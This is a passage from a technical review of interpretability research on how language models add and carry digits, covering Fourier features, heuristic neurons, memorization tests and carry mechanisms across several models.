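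This division between the last digit and rough size resembles the Clock algorithm's short and long circles. The last digit fixes a number's position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, while the long circle and the line give its rough size. The division also explains how a model can get 95 without a separate carry. The size estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum, and a larger error would give an answer that is off by a multiple of 10, like most of GPT-J's mistakes.

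The two accounts describe the step in between differently. In Claude, the feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums, with no angles involved. Some of the features that matter respond to numbers that begin with certain digits, and a few circles do not describe this pattern well. Yet a table entry and a set of periodic neurons could be two descriptions of similar activity, because the training method for the replacement favors features that are active on few prompts.

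The researchers also tested the table-like feature by intervention. In a reference to volume 36 of a journal, the model predicts the year 1995 by adding the volume number to a year that ends in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature determines the last digit. The full diagram of the two paths is less certain because it describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original model's activations.

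When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, its reply gave the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They repeated the analysis on that conversation and found the same two paths behind the answer 95. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, and learned to add separately, by predicting answers. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

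### Where Fourier features explain little

Periodic features matter much less in some models than in others. Juan and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the 11 answer directions closest to Fourier features had 84 percent of the full subspace's effect in Llama-3.1-8B but only 23 percent in Gemma4-12B-it.

In Llama, the remaining five directions did little when swapped without the others. In Gemma, the remaining 11 produced only 7 percent of the full effect, which required swapping both halves together. However, swapping only the nine directions that align best with the output weights for the ten digits still controlled part of Gemma's answer. It made Gemma write the source prompt's first digit with a probability of 94.7 percent.

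A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Juan and colleagues steered each model toward a chosen number by setting its Fourier features to that number's angles. This made the chosen number the top prediction in 52 percent of cases in Llama. In Gemma, it did so in about 5 percent of cases, close to chance, at every layer and position they tried.

From about layer 35 of 48, Gemma's vectors for different sums begin to line up around a circle by last digit, and the pattern is clear by layer 38. The steering results show that a clear circle can have little influence on the answer, so this geometry alone is not enough to conclude that Gemma adds like Llama.

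The comparison is not entirely even, because eleven directions make up about two thirds of Llama's 16-dimensional subspace but only half of Gemma's 22-dimensional one. A swap also counts as successful only if the whole answer is right, so a swap that changes just one of Gemma's two digit tokens scores zero. The 23 percent therefore doesn't measure how much information the directions carry.

The 84 percent for Llama is also limited evidence for the Fourier features, because much of what the swap transfers could lie outside them. Even the 11 directions closest to these features overlap with them only modestly. Their average squared cosine is 13.1 percent, where 100 percent would mean that they lay entirely within the Fourier directions. In Gemma the average is 2.6 percent. The 52 percent success rate for steering is more direct evidence that the Fourier features matter in Llama.

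Gemma might also use periodic features of some quantity other than the whole sum, as small networks that learn modular multiplication do. Those networks seemed to use nearly every possible frequency until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyzed the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, and found that only a few frequencies mattered. Because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, the individual digits are an obvious alternative to test.

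## Calculation or recall of stored answers

A model that does not add by rotating circles may calculate the sum another way or recall it. The claim that language models "memorize" arithmetic can mean that a model stores an answer for every problem, or that it stores many partial rules, such as "the sum is between 50 and 80" and "the sum ends in 2", which together single out one answer. Both differ from a general procedure, which applies the same steps to any operands. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts in its pure form.

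| Test | Answer table | Combined rules | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operands never seen together in training | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses | Right where the rules are strong enough | Right |
| Removing a few neurons | Individual problems fail | All problems that fit the lost rules get weaker | All problems that need the lost step fail |
| Putting the carry from 27+35 into 21+35 | No carry to swap | Some rules change, with no guaranteed answer | 66 |

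These predictions can be harder to tell apart in real networks. A network could store its answer table in shared neurons, so that removing a few neurons would also impair its answers to unrelated problems. Calculation also involves some recall, since anyone who adds by the schoolbook method has memorized the 100 sums of two single digits. Calculation and recall differ in how much of a problem each stored item covers.

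Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, and 500,500 ordered pairs of these numbers have a sum in that range. A model with 8 billion parameters could store that many answers if they all appeared in its training data, so limited capacity does not rule out a stored table of answers.

### Accuracy and the frequency of numbers

Early evidence for memorization came from counting how often numbers appear in training text. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-J and two smaller models whose training text is public. The researchers asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with a first operand below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. They compared accuracy between the most common and least common tenths of first operands.

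With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9 percent of the multiplications and 88.2 percent of the additions right. The accuracy gap between common and uncommon operands was 77.6 percentage points for multiplication and 16.8 points for addition. These gaps grew to 89.9 and 21.9 points when the researchers instead counted how often the first operand and the answer appeared within a few words of each other.

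Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to reason would do about equally well on common and uncommon numbers. A table of stored answers would produce the accuracy gap between them, but so could a general procedure that receives a less accurate encoding of uncommon numbers. Small and round numbers also tend to be common in text and easy to multiply, which could contribute to the gap. Even the "rare" numbers in this study appear millions of times in the training text, so the study does not compare seen numbers with unseen ones. The results show that training frequency matters, especially for multiplication, but they do not show what the model has stored.

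### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the stored items. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on bare prompts such as "226−68=", with all four basic operations and operands up to 300. In Llama3-8B, a linear probe could recover the answer only at the last token, from layer 16 on, so they examined the MLP neurons there. They patched neurons one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the answer. When they kept only the highest-ranked neurons in these layers, about 200 per layer or 1.5 percent, and set the others to their average values, the model retained most of its performance.

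They then sorted these neurons by the problems that activate them. For each neuron, they recorded its activation for every pair of operands. If the neuron's output vector promoted answers directly, they multiplied each activation by how much the vector adds to the correct answer's score. To test a rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180", they counted the problems that satisfy it, took the same number of problems with the highest values for that neuron, and measured the overlap between the two sets. They assigned the rule to the neuron if the overlap was above 60 percent, and one neuron could have several rules.

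For each operation, 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule. Most types of rule concern a property of an operand or the result, such as its range, its remainder when divided by a given number, or a pattern in its digits, like 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place. Other neurons respond when the two operands are equal. For division, some neurons promote a short list of unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

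The study's running example is 226−68=158. One neuron in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. The table combines that neuron's rule with three made-up rules of the same general types. Each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it.

| Answer | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
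| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each rule fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all four. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a "bag of heuristics" because the rules can contribute in any order and none depends on the others. However, applying a rule about the result requires some arithmetic. A neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if it or an earlier component has at least roughly subtracted 68 from 226.

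### Removing the rules

To test whether the model uses these rules, the researchers set all the neurons for one rule to zero. They compared 100 problems that fit the rule with 100 that did not. For most rules, accuracy fell more on the problems that fit. The average drop was 29 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 95 percent. The combined-rules hypothesis predicts a partial loss of this kind, because the remaining rules still favor the right answer. Some neurons also respond to only some of the problems their rule covers.

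In a second experiment, the researchers chose a problem, identified the rules it fits, and removed the neurons that matched those rules best. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. The result is strong evidence that the neurons matter, but weaker evidence that they form a bag of heuristics. The sorting method favors neurons that are active on the problem and, in many cases, promote its answer. Removing these neurons would do more damage than removing others even if the model used a general procedure.

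In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama3-8B, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons together added less to the correct answer's score. The model therefore seems to fail when its rules promote the correct answer too weakly, rather than because it has too few rules, although the difference in score was small.

Nikankin and colleagues also asked whether the rules replaced an earlier method during training. They analyzed versions of Pythia-6.9B saved every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually. At each stage, the neurons that kept the same rule until the end accounted for an average of 79 percent of the rule neurons' total contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. On the project page for *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they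 say these results make a separate, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely.

This analysis can't show what came before training step 23,000, the first step tested at which the model was reasonably good at arithmetic. The model was also still weak at the end of training. The finished Pythia-6.9B got 30 percent of additions and 4 percent of subtractions right in this study, compared with 97 and 96 percent for Llama3-8B. A model that has only partly learned to add may rely on separate rules that a better one combines into something more general. The findings also may not apply to models with single-digit tokens, which the study did not include.

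### Are the rules parts of a procedure?

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe GPT-J's neurons as reading from a helix, and their periodic formula preserved about 75 percent of the neurons' performance. This sounds like a direct conflict with the bag of heuristics, but the same neuron can pass both tests. Suppose a neuron responds to the result r as

cos(2π(r − 3)/5)

This feature equals 1 when r leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5, 0.309 for remainders of 2 and 4, and −0.809 for remainders of 0 and 1. The 20% of problems that activate it most are exactly those with a remainder of 3. The sorting method would therefore give it a perfect score for the rule "remainder 3", even though it is a pure Fourier feature.

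Conversely, Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula would be a fairly good fit for a neuron that responds only to sums ending in 2. Apart from a constant, that neuron's response is a combination of cosines with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, and three of those periods are in the formula. We therefore can't use either the 91 percent or the 75 percent figure to choose between the two descriptions.

The accounts make different predictions about neurons that respond to a range of results. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 should respond equally to those from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280, unless it also reads the helix's linear component or a component with a period longer than 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested sums only up to 198, so few such repetitions could appear.

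The descriptions also differ on whether the neurons are coordinated. Neurons that jointly encode an angle must cover the whole circle, whereas independent rules could leave some remainders poorly covered. The period-5 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B seem coordinated, since their combined output roughly tracks the right angle across starting hours. This combined output is better evidence of a shared procedure than any single neuron's pattern.

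In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose that many heuristics are fragments of a digit-by-digit procedure. A neuron that activates for results from 900 to 999 could belong to a group that produces the hundreds digit, and one that activates for even results could belong to a group that produces the units digit. They examined the highest-scoring neurons for each digit position in Llama 3 8B and found both examples in the expected groups. But they had selected these neurons because their activations varied with the digit in that position, so some agreement was inevitable. Their stronger evidence is that swapping the activations of such a group can change a single digit of the answer. A neuron for results from 150 to 180 fits this account less easily, because detecting that range requires both the hundreds and the tens digit.

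A more decisive experiment would leave some combinations out of training, for example by never pairing an operand ending in 7 with one ending in 8. If the model adds angles, it should still get the omitted sums right, because it would have learned the angles of 7 and 8 from other sums. A table of last digits, like the one that seems to supply the 5 in Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36+59, would have no entry for 7 and 8.

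For addition, the neuron evidence is equally consistent with a procedure built from specialized parts and a bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues say that some heuristics rely on Fourier features, which they regard as part of the mechanism. Their bag-of-heuristics account has more support in division, where a neuron that promotes 4, 5 and 7 is hard to explain as part of a circle or a digit. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* treats each operation separately because many important neurons matter for only some operations, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether these neurons are also used for problems in words and code.

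### Learning one digit at a time

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that models learn arithmetic as a series of shortcuts between digits. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on between 6,480 and 64,800 multiplications of three- to five-digit numbers, with spaces between the digits so that each had its own token. The models got the first and last digits of the answers right more than 95 percent of the time, but on the harder problems their accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10 percent, no better than guessing.

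They explain this pattern with "subgroups", each of which links some of the input digits to one digit of the answer. To measure a subgroup's quality, they set all the other input digits to zero, multiplied, and counted how often the chosen digit of the answer was still right. In 48×39=1872, the units digits alone give 8×9=72 and therefore the final 2. The leading digits give 40×30=1200 and therefore the initial 1. But the 7 comes from

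4×9 + 8×3 + 7 = 67

where the last 7 is the carry from 72. No pair of input digits determines it. The leading-digit shortcut can also fail, as in 93×47=4371, where 90×40 gives 3600.

Across positions, the quality of the subgroups with the fewest digits follows the same U shape as the models' accuracy. Deng and colleagues conclude that models learn the simplest shortcuts first and add more digits only when they have to. However, a model that gradually learned the schoolbook method would probably show the same pattern, since the middle columns need the most products and carries. The shortcut for the last digit is also a correct step of that method.

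A second experiment changed the rules of arithmetic. The researchers trained the models on tasks such as a+b+15 and a×b×4, under which 13×10 is 520. They also used modular tasks that keep only a remainder. To measure the variety of possible answers, they used entropy,

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of problems with the answer c. Sums of two two-digit numbers have an entropy of 7.21 bits, and adding a constant leaves it unchanged. Accuracy also changed little, by at most 1.4 points for the altered additions and 3.7 points for the altered multiplications. When the task was to give only the last digit of the sum, entropy fell to 3.32 bits and accuracy rose by 26.1 points in Gemma and 13.7 points in Llama.

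These results suggest that the variety of answers affects how hard a task is to learn, but they do not show that the models lack a procedure. A model that can add could learn to add another 15, and one digit should be easier to produce than three by any method. The multiplication results rule out a table of complete answers as the source of the correct last digits. There are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and the largest training set had 64,800 examples. Recall of whole products would also not explain why the models get the first and last digits of new products right and the middle digits wrong.

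### Memorizing wrong answers

A model can produce 62 for 27+35 by either recalling the answer or calculating it, so it is hard to tell which it did when the answer is correct. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) separated the two by teaching a model some wrong answers. They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 sums of numbers from 1000 to 4999, with 5 percent of the answers replaced by random numbers in which every digit was wrong. The model could reproduce an answer such as 3012+2473=7143 only by memorizing it, since the correct sum is 5485.

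By the end of training, the model reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still solved new sums almost perfectly. It trained on only 0.25 percent of the 16 million possible problems, so it could not have stored an answer for each one. Du and colleagues mainly analyze the first digit of the answer, which a model can often work out from the operands' leading digits. But a table of leading digits alone would be right only about half the time, because about half the sums carry into the thousands.

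The model learned to calculate before it memorized. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct answer to nearly all the problems with wrong labels, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000, it began to give the wrong answers from the labels instead. Even after this switch, the correct digit appeared partway through the network. When the researchers applied the output matrix to the vector at layer 2, the correct first digit was the top prediction for about 50 percent of the memorized problems, and the memorized digit was for about 10 percent. At layer 3, the memorized digit was nearly always the top prediction.

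Du and colleagues also tested whether the memorized wrong answers were stored in a look-up table keyed by the problem's digits. Such a table should fail if part of the key is missing. Blocking attention heads that read the operands' leading digits severely damaged ordinary addition but had less effect on the memorized answers. Blocking the heads that read the next digits damaged the memorized answers about as much as blocking the first group did, but damaged ordinary addition only slightly. The memorized answers therefore seem to depend on several pieces of information, none of which is essential on its own.

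Memorization changed individual neurons only slightly. One neuron responded to sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000, both before and after memorization. Its overall pattern stayed largely the same, but its activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18 on 3536+4028, for which the model had memorized 6108 instead of the correct 7564. Du and colleagues call such local exceptions "outlier heuristics". The model lost most of the memorized answers but still solved new sums when they replaced the activations of its later MLP neurons with those from an earlier version of the model.

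The model thus stored exceptions by adjusting neurons it already used for addition. Large pretrained models may not store correct answers the same way. A wrong answer has to override the calculation, but a common fact such as 2+2=4 agrees with it, so the model might recall it directly. Du and colleagues' clearest test of whether memorized answers need an intermediate result also comes from a different task, questions about chains of relationships between people.

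In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ranked components of the MLP weights in OLMo-2 7B, a pretrained model, by how sensitive the training loss is to them, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. Memorized passages activated the low-ranked components more strongly than other text did. Removing those components made the model recite less memorized text, but it also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts, while logical reasoning and answering from facts in the prompt held up. Merullo and colleagues attribute the harm to the loss of specialized weights, whether or not the model has memorized the particular problems. The harm to arithmetic does not by itself show that the model recalls stored answers, because most text contains no sums, and so weights that carry out a general procedure for addition would also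 matter little on average.

### Which kinds of memorization remain possible

Du and colleagues' small model solved far more sums than it had seen in training, so it cannot have relied on a complete table of stored answers. Such a table is also very unlikely to be the main method in Llama3-8B, because the important neurons respond to whole classes of problems, and removing them makes the model worse at that class. This evidence is indirect, since nobody outside Meta can check which sums Llama3-8B saw in training. Du and colleagues' results are also evidence against a separate look-up table for exceptions, but only in small models.

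A model may still store smaller items, such as sums of two digits, rules about ranges and remainders, or the answers to a few very common problems, and combine them to solve problems it has never seen. For addition, no experiment has yet distinguished a well-coordinated set of such rules from a general procedure. These models do not have a general procedure in the strictest sense, which would work equally well for all operands. Llama3-8B gets 97 percent of additions right but only 84 percent of multiplications, even with operands no larger than 300 and answers that fit in one token.

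## Carries in the addition of two numbers

The schoolbook procedure adds each column separately and connects the columns only through the carry. A model that follows this procedure must represent carries in some form, while a model that estimates the size of the whole sum can get the tens digit without them. Finding a representation of the carry would be good evidence for a column-by-column procedure, but researchers have had more trouble locating one than locating representations of the operands or the sum.

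A carry can depend on columns far to the right. The sum of 13337 and 16662 is 29999, but raising the last digit of the second number by one changes every digit of the sum, giving 30000. A column that adds up to 8 or less never produces a carry, and one that adds up to 10 or more always does. A column that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. Because models write the leftmost digit first, they have to work out the whole chain of carries before they write anything.

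The carry is also easy to confuse with the digit it changes, because for some pairs of prompts, such as 21+35 and 27+35, swapping the carry gives the same answer as swapping the digit.

### Small transformers trained only on arithmetic

Transformers can learn to compute carries explicitly. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small models from scratch on addition, subtraction or both, using numbers with 5 to 15 digits and one token per digit. An earlier one-layer model had added a carry only when the two digits in the column to the right summed to 10 or more by themselves, so it answered 901 instead of 1001 for 555+446. Quirke and colleagues therefore made 60 percent of the training examples hard cases that are otherwise rare, mainly long chains of carries. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than 10 errors in a million problems.

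From the attention patterns and ablations of the accurate models, they derived an algorithm that gives each column one of three states:

- 0 if the two digits add up to 8 or less
- 1 if they add up to 10 or more
- uncertain if they add up to 9

An uncertain column takes the state of the column to its right. The units column is never uncertain because nothing can carry into it. In 555+448, the units add up to 13, so their state is 1. The tens and the hundreds each add up to 9, so both columns are uncertain. Both therefore take state 1, and the answer is 1003.

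An automated search found components for every step of this algorithm in all 27 accurate models that could add. In one five-digit model, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 components, counting each attention head or MLP separately at each token position, and set the rest to their average outputs. The model retained 94 percent of its accuracy, but none when they kept a random set of 48 components instead. In four models studied more closely, swapping only the carry that decides a digit changed that digit and no others, while swaps between problems with the same carry did not change it.

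Even in these models, no single component was necessary. In a six-digit model that also subtracts, three heads deliver the borrow, subtraction's equivalent of the carry. Patching all three changed the affected digit every time, but patching any one did almost nothing. Testing one head at a time would therefore have missed the borrow.

These models have about 10 million parameters, and their training data contained far more long carries than ordinary text does. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models add the same way.

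### A carry or a tens digit?

Probes can often detect carries in pretrained models. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) trained linear probes on the last token of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three-digit sums. Separate probes predicted whether the units, tens and hundreds columns produced a carry, using equal numbers of examples with and without one. Accuracy began to rise steadily from 50 percent at about layer 14 and was close to 100 percent by layer 19. The operands reach the last token at roughly the same layers in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

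Yan describes this evidence as diagnostic rather than causal. As with probes for the sum, the probe may be adding the digits itself, so the model may not have computed the carry.

To test the carry causally, Mueller and colleagues used DAS in the MIB benchmark to look for a 16-dimensional carry subspace in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They searched every layer at two positions, the final token of the second operand and the last token of the prompt. Half of the source prompts were random. The other half kept the tens digits of the base prompt but changed whether the units carried, as when 17+75=92 was paired with 11+71=82. The table compares this source with an unrelated one, 30+47=77, and gives the answer that each kind of swap should produce for 17+75.

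| Quantity taken from the source | Source 11+71 | Source 30+47 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | 82 | 82 |
| Tens digit of the answer | 82 | 72 |
| Whole sum | 82 | 77 |

A subspace that holds the tens digit, or even the whole answer, scores perfectly on the test for a carry when the source is 11+71, but only a subspace that holds the carry itself does so when the source is 30+47. When Mueller and colleagues applied DAS to Llama with matched sources, it appeared to find the carry at the last token in the middle layers, but it failed completely with random sources. They conclude that the subspace probably held the tens digit.

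The benchmark's summary score averages the results for random and matched pairs, which makes the result look better than it is. The best layer reached an IIA of 65 percent in Llama and 35 percent in Gemma. A patch that did nothing would score about 25 percent, because the carry already agrees in half of the random pairs and in none of the matched ones. A patch that transferred the source's whole answer would score about 50 percent if the matched pairs all resembled the one above. If Llama's subspace was right on every matched pair, it was right on only 30 percent of random pairs, compared with about 50 percent for a patch that did nothing.

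A high score on random pairs might not be conclusive either. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that a subspace can pass swap tests through spurious pathways, and the carry in two-digit addition is one of its two examples.

### Swapping the neurons for one digit

Another approach is to change the units column and see whether the tens digit also changes. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues did this in Llama 3 8B, using the groups of MLP neurons they had found for each digit of the answer. A neuron belonged to a group if its activation separated problems with different digits in that column well enough to pass a threshold. On average, about 60 percent of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of these groups.

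They first tested the groups on sums without carries. When they replaced the units neurons' activations in 347+231=578 with those from 261+512=773, the answer became 573, which has the units digit of the second sum and the other digits of the first. Across 200 pairs, such swaps produced the intended answer 51 percent of the time for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds.

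They then used a source with a carry, 347+415=762, where the units add up to 12. If the units neurons also supplied the carry, moving their activations into 347+231 should have given 582. Instead, the probability of 572 rose the most, and that of 582 much less. Similarly, when they moved the activations of the tens neurons from 347+482=829 into 347+231, the model gave 528 a higher probability than 628.

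Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles the carry. Their method could easily have missed the neurons involved in carrying, because they selected the groups of neurons using only problems without carries. A neuron that responds only when the units digits produce a carry would have been inactive on all of those problems and could not have passed the threshold.

Another possibility is that no component passes a carry from the units to the tens. The last token's vector still contains the base operands during the swap, so neurons that compute the tens digit directly from 347 and 231 would keep producing a 7. That would explain why the swap changed only the units digit.

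### Heads that look one column ahead

Models with single-digit tokens write the first digit of the answer before they need the others, which makes the information they use for the carry easier to isolate. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied three such models, mainly Mistral-7B. They changed one digit so that the sum gained a carry, patched the information that individual attention heads read from that digit, and measured how much this raised the probability of the higher first digit.

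When the carry came from the column immediately to the right, a few heads in the middle layers had effects of up to about 50 percentage points. When the carry had to pass through one column that added up to 9, the largest effect was about 2 points. The important heads attend to the two digits just to the right of the column the model is about to write, and their attention moves one column further with each new digit. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes similar staircase patterns in small addition models and in three language models.

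Wang and colleagues then stopped the two most important heads from reading the next column. The table gives accuracy on sums with a carry from that column.

| Model | No change | Two carry heads blocked | Random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 96.8% |

Most of the changed answers were what the model would write if it added the column correctly but left out the carry. This suggests damage to the carry rather than to addition in general. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) likewise interprets a digit that is one too low as a lost carry and a digit that is one too high as an extra carry.

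The heads matter for carrying, but they seem to transmit information about a digit, which the model later combines with the other digit, rather than a finished carry. In a further test, Wang and colleagues used pairs of sums without carries. For instance, neither 42+13 nor 40+18 has a carry, but putting the 8 from the second sum into the first gives 42+18, which does. Such patches worked about as well as patches from sums with a carry. A carry computed in the source prompt cannot explain this result, because the source sums had none.

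This also helps explain why the models fail on long chains. The digits in the next column are 3 and 6 in both 13337+16663 and 13337+16662, so a head that reads only those digits cannot distinguish the two sums. For chains of more than three columns, Mistral-7B gave nearly the same probabilities whether or not there was a carry at the end.

To see how much of this they could repair, Wang and colleagues adjusted the attention weights while Mistral-7B was writing its answer. If no carry was due, they blocked the heads from reading the next column. If one was due, they increased attention to the digits where it began. Accuracy on 20-digit sums rose from 2 to 38 percent. However, the program that adjusts the weights calculates where the carries are, so the model no longer has to do the hardest part. The improvement shows that later layers can use the right information when they receive it, but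 not that Mistral-7B can find a distant carry. Even with this help, accuracy was close to zero for 60-digit sums, partly because the model lined up the wrong digits.

### Carries in written working

A model that writes out its working can state the carry in words, as in "carry the 1". Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for a matching internal variable in two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. One had been through only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and the final version had also been through preference training and reinforcement learning.

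Linear probes could partly decode whether a column received a carry. At the last token of the prompt, average accuracy across layers was 71 percent in the earlier version and 74 percent in the final one, compared with 57 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Two thirds of the way through the written working, accuracy was only 57 and 61 percent, respectively. These results provide little evidence that the models keep a linearly readable carry in their activations while they write, but each probe was trained on fewer than 200 problems, so the probes may have missed information.

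Dalton then tried to change the carry while the model worked through the addition. The two four-digit problems in each pair differed in the carry into one column, so swapping that carry should have changed only that column's digit in the answer. Boundless DAS produced the predicted answer for 1 of 64 test pairs in the earlier version and 8 of 64 in the final one. Activation patching on the eight tokens before the column's calculation never produced the predicted answer. Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions.

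The patch may have been in the wrong location. Its size was not the problem, since the learned subspaces covered about half of the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. Dalton tested DAS at four layers and two positions in the text, and the combination that worked best on the tuning problems was layer 7 at the position just before the column's calculation. If an earlier sentence already contains the carry, later layers can read it from there regardless of the patch.

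Another of Dalton's experiments supports this explanation. Blocking the final model's attention to the statement that used a carry disrupted its answers no more than blocking a random statement. Also blocking the preceding statement, where the model had worked out the carry, caused more disruption than blocking a random pair of statements, but it disrupted other digits too, so the effect was not specific to the carry. However, the written working clearly affects the answer. When Dalton gave the earlier version ten complete but incorrect workings for problems it could otherwise solve, it repeated the wrong answer every time.

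### Why the swaps fail

Looking in the wrong place could explain Dalton's negative result, and perhaps that of Baeumel and colleagues, but it explains MIB's less convincingly. Mueller and colleagues searched every layer at the last token, and in Llama-3-8B that token holds everything needed for the answer by layer 17. If Llama-3.1-8B kept a carry in a small linear subspace of the residual stream, the search should have had a good chance of finding it.

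The carry could still exist briefly inside a layer. Feucht and colleagues found that one MLP in Llama-3.1-8B produces most of the sum in a single step. A neuron in that MLP could respond to units digits that add up to 10 or more and directly raise the tens digit of the answer. The residual stream would then contain the operands before the MLP and the sum after it, without ever containing a separate carry. Swapping in the activations of individual neurons in that layer from random source prompts would test this.

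Mueller and colleagues suggest that the carry may have a nonlinear encoding, which DAS cannot isolate because DAS swaps linear subspaces. The direction of the carry may also depend on the other digits. Yan later found that the directions for digits in Llama-3-8B rotate from one context to another. If the carry's direction does too, a single fixed subspace would fail to isolate it. The high accuracy of linear carry probes in Llama-3-8B-Instruct is some evidence against both ideas, but only if the probes detect a carry that the model has computed, rather than computing it from the digits.

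The remaining explanation is that these models have no separate carry. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to combine an estimate of the sum's size with the sum's last digit, and the long circle of the helix also gives the tens digit without a carrying step. Adding this way would produce the results that Mueller and colleagues and Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama, where the tens digit was easy to swap but the carry was not, and changing the units neurons didn't affect the tens digit. This is the simplest explanation of the evidence so far for models that write the whole answer as one token, although failing to find a carry doesn't prove that there isn't one.

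The evidence is less satisfactory for models that write one digit at a time. Wang and colleagues' experiments show that information from the next column reaches the last token through a few attention heads and determines whether the digit goes up by one. Later layers could reduce that information to a carry or use it to choose the digit directly. One could test this by swapping a subspace of the last token's vector, after these heads, between sums whose next columns are 7+5 and 6+8. If the subspace holds only the carry, the swap should have no effect, because both columns produce a carry.

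Training data may determine which method a model learns. With random digits, the next column adds up to 9 only one time in ten, so a model that predicts carries from that column alone still gets about 95 percent of the digits right. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) argues that the training data of large pretrained models never required them to learn a systematic carry. The study's small multiplication model learned an explicit carry when the format included a separator token before each answer digit.

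Wang and colleagues found a similar change in a pretrained model. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on many sums with long chains, and it developed a head that attends directly to the digit where the carry begins. Blocking this head reduced accuracy on ten-column chains from 92 to 54 percent, but accuracy on carries from the next column stayed at 100 percent, so the model had kept its original method for the easy cases. The fine-tuned model's accuracy still fell sharply on chains longer than those in its training data.

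## Partial sums and the addition of three or more numbers

To add 27+35+14, most people first work out 27+35=62 and then add 14. A language model could do the same while it reads the prompt, because the vectors at "35" and the second "+" can contain information about both 27 and 35 before the model reads 14. It could also keep the three numbers separate and add them at the last token. A third number also makes carrying harder, because a column can carry a 2 as well as a 1.

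### Does the model form a+b first?

Llama-3-8B does not need to compute a partial sum before the last token. Mamidanna and colleagues tested a restricted version of the model in which no earlier token could combine two operands, and it kept nearly all its correct answers to sums of three numbers. It also kept 99.5 percent of its correct answers for a−b−c and 94.4 percent for a+b−c. It kept only 31 percent for a−b+c, but the unrestricted model solved just 30 percent of those problems. Llama-3.1-8B, which solves nearly all the a−b+c problems, kept 97 percent under the same restrictions.

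The full model might still form partial sums at earlier tokens without depending on them. It could also form one at the last token. The main heads that Khan and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B deliver b and c one layer before a, so the MLP in between could start adding b and c before a arrives, the opposite of the usual order.

The most direct search for a+b used a much smaller model. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger fine-tuned the 12-layer GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They used DAS to look for each number, each pair's sum and the total. Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could swap only the total. In between, swaps of the partial sums worked some of the time, and swaps of a+b worked more often than swaps of a+c or b+c. They suggest this is because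 the model can attend to a but not to c when it processes b.

The advantage of a+b is weak evidence that the model has added the two numbers, because a subspace that holds a and b separately would pass the same test. The third number, c, on its own also did better than the other variables in these layers, and the two results may be the same finding. Moving a+b from one prompt into another should produce the same answer as moving c in the opposite direction, so both swaps would do well if c stayed separate for longer. The search also covered all token positions at once, so it can't show where a partial sum might be.

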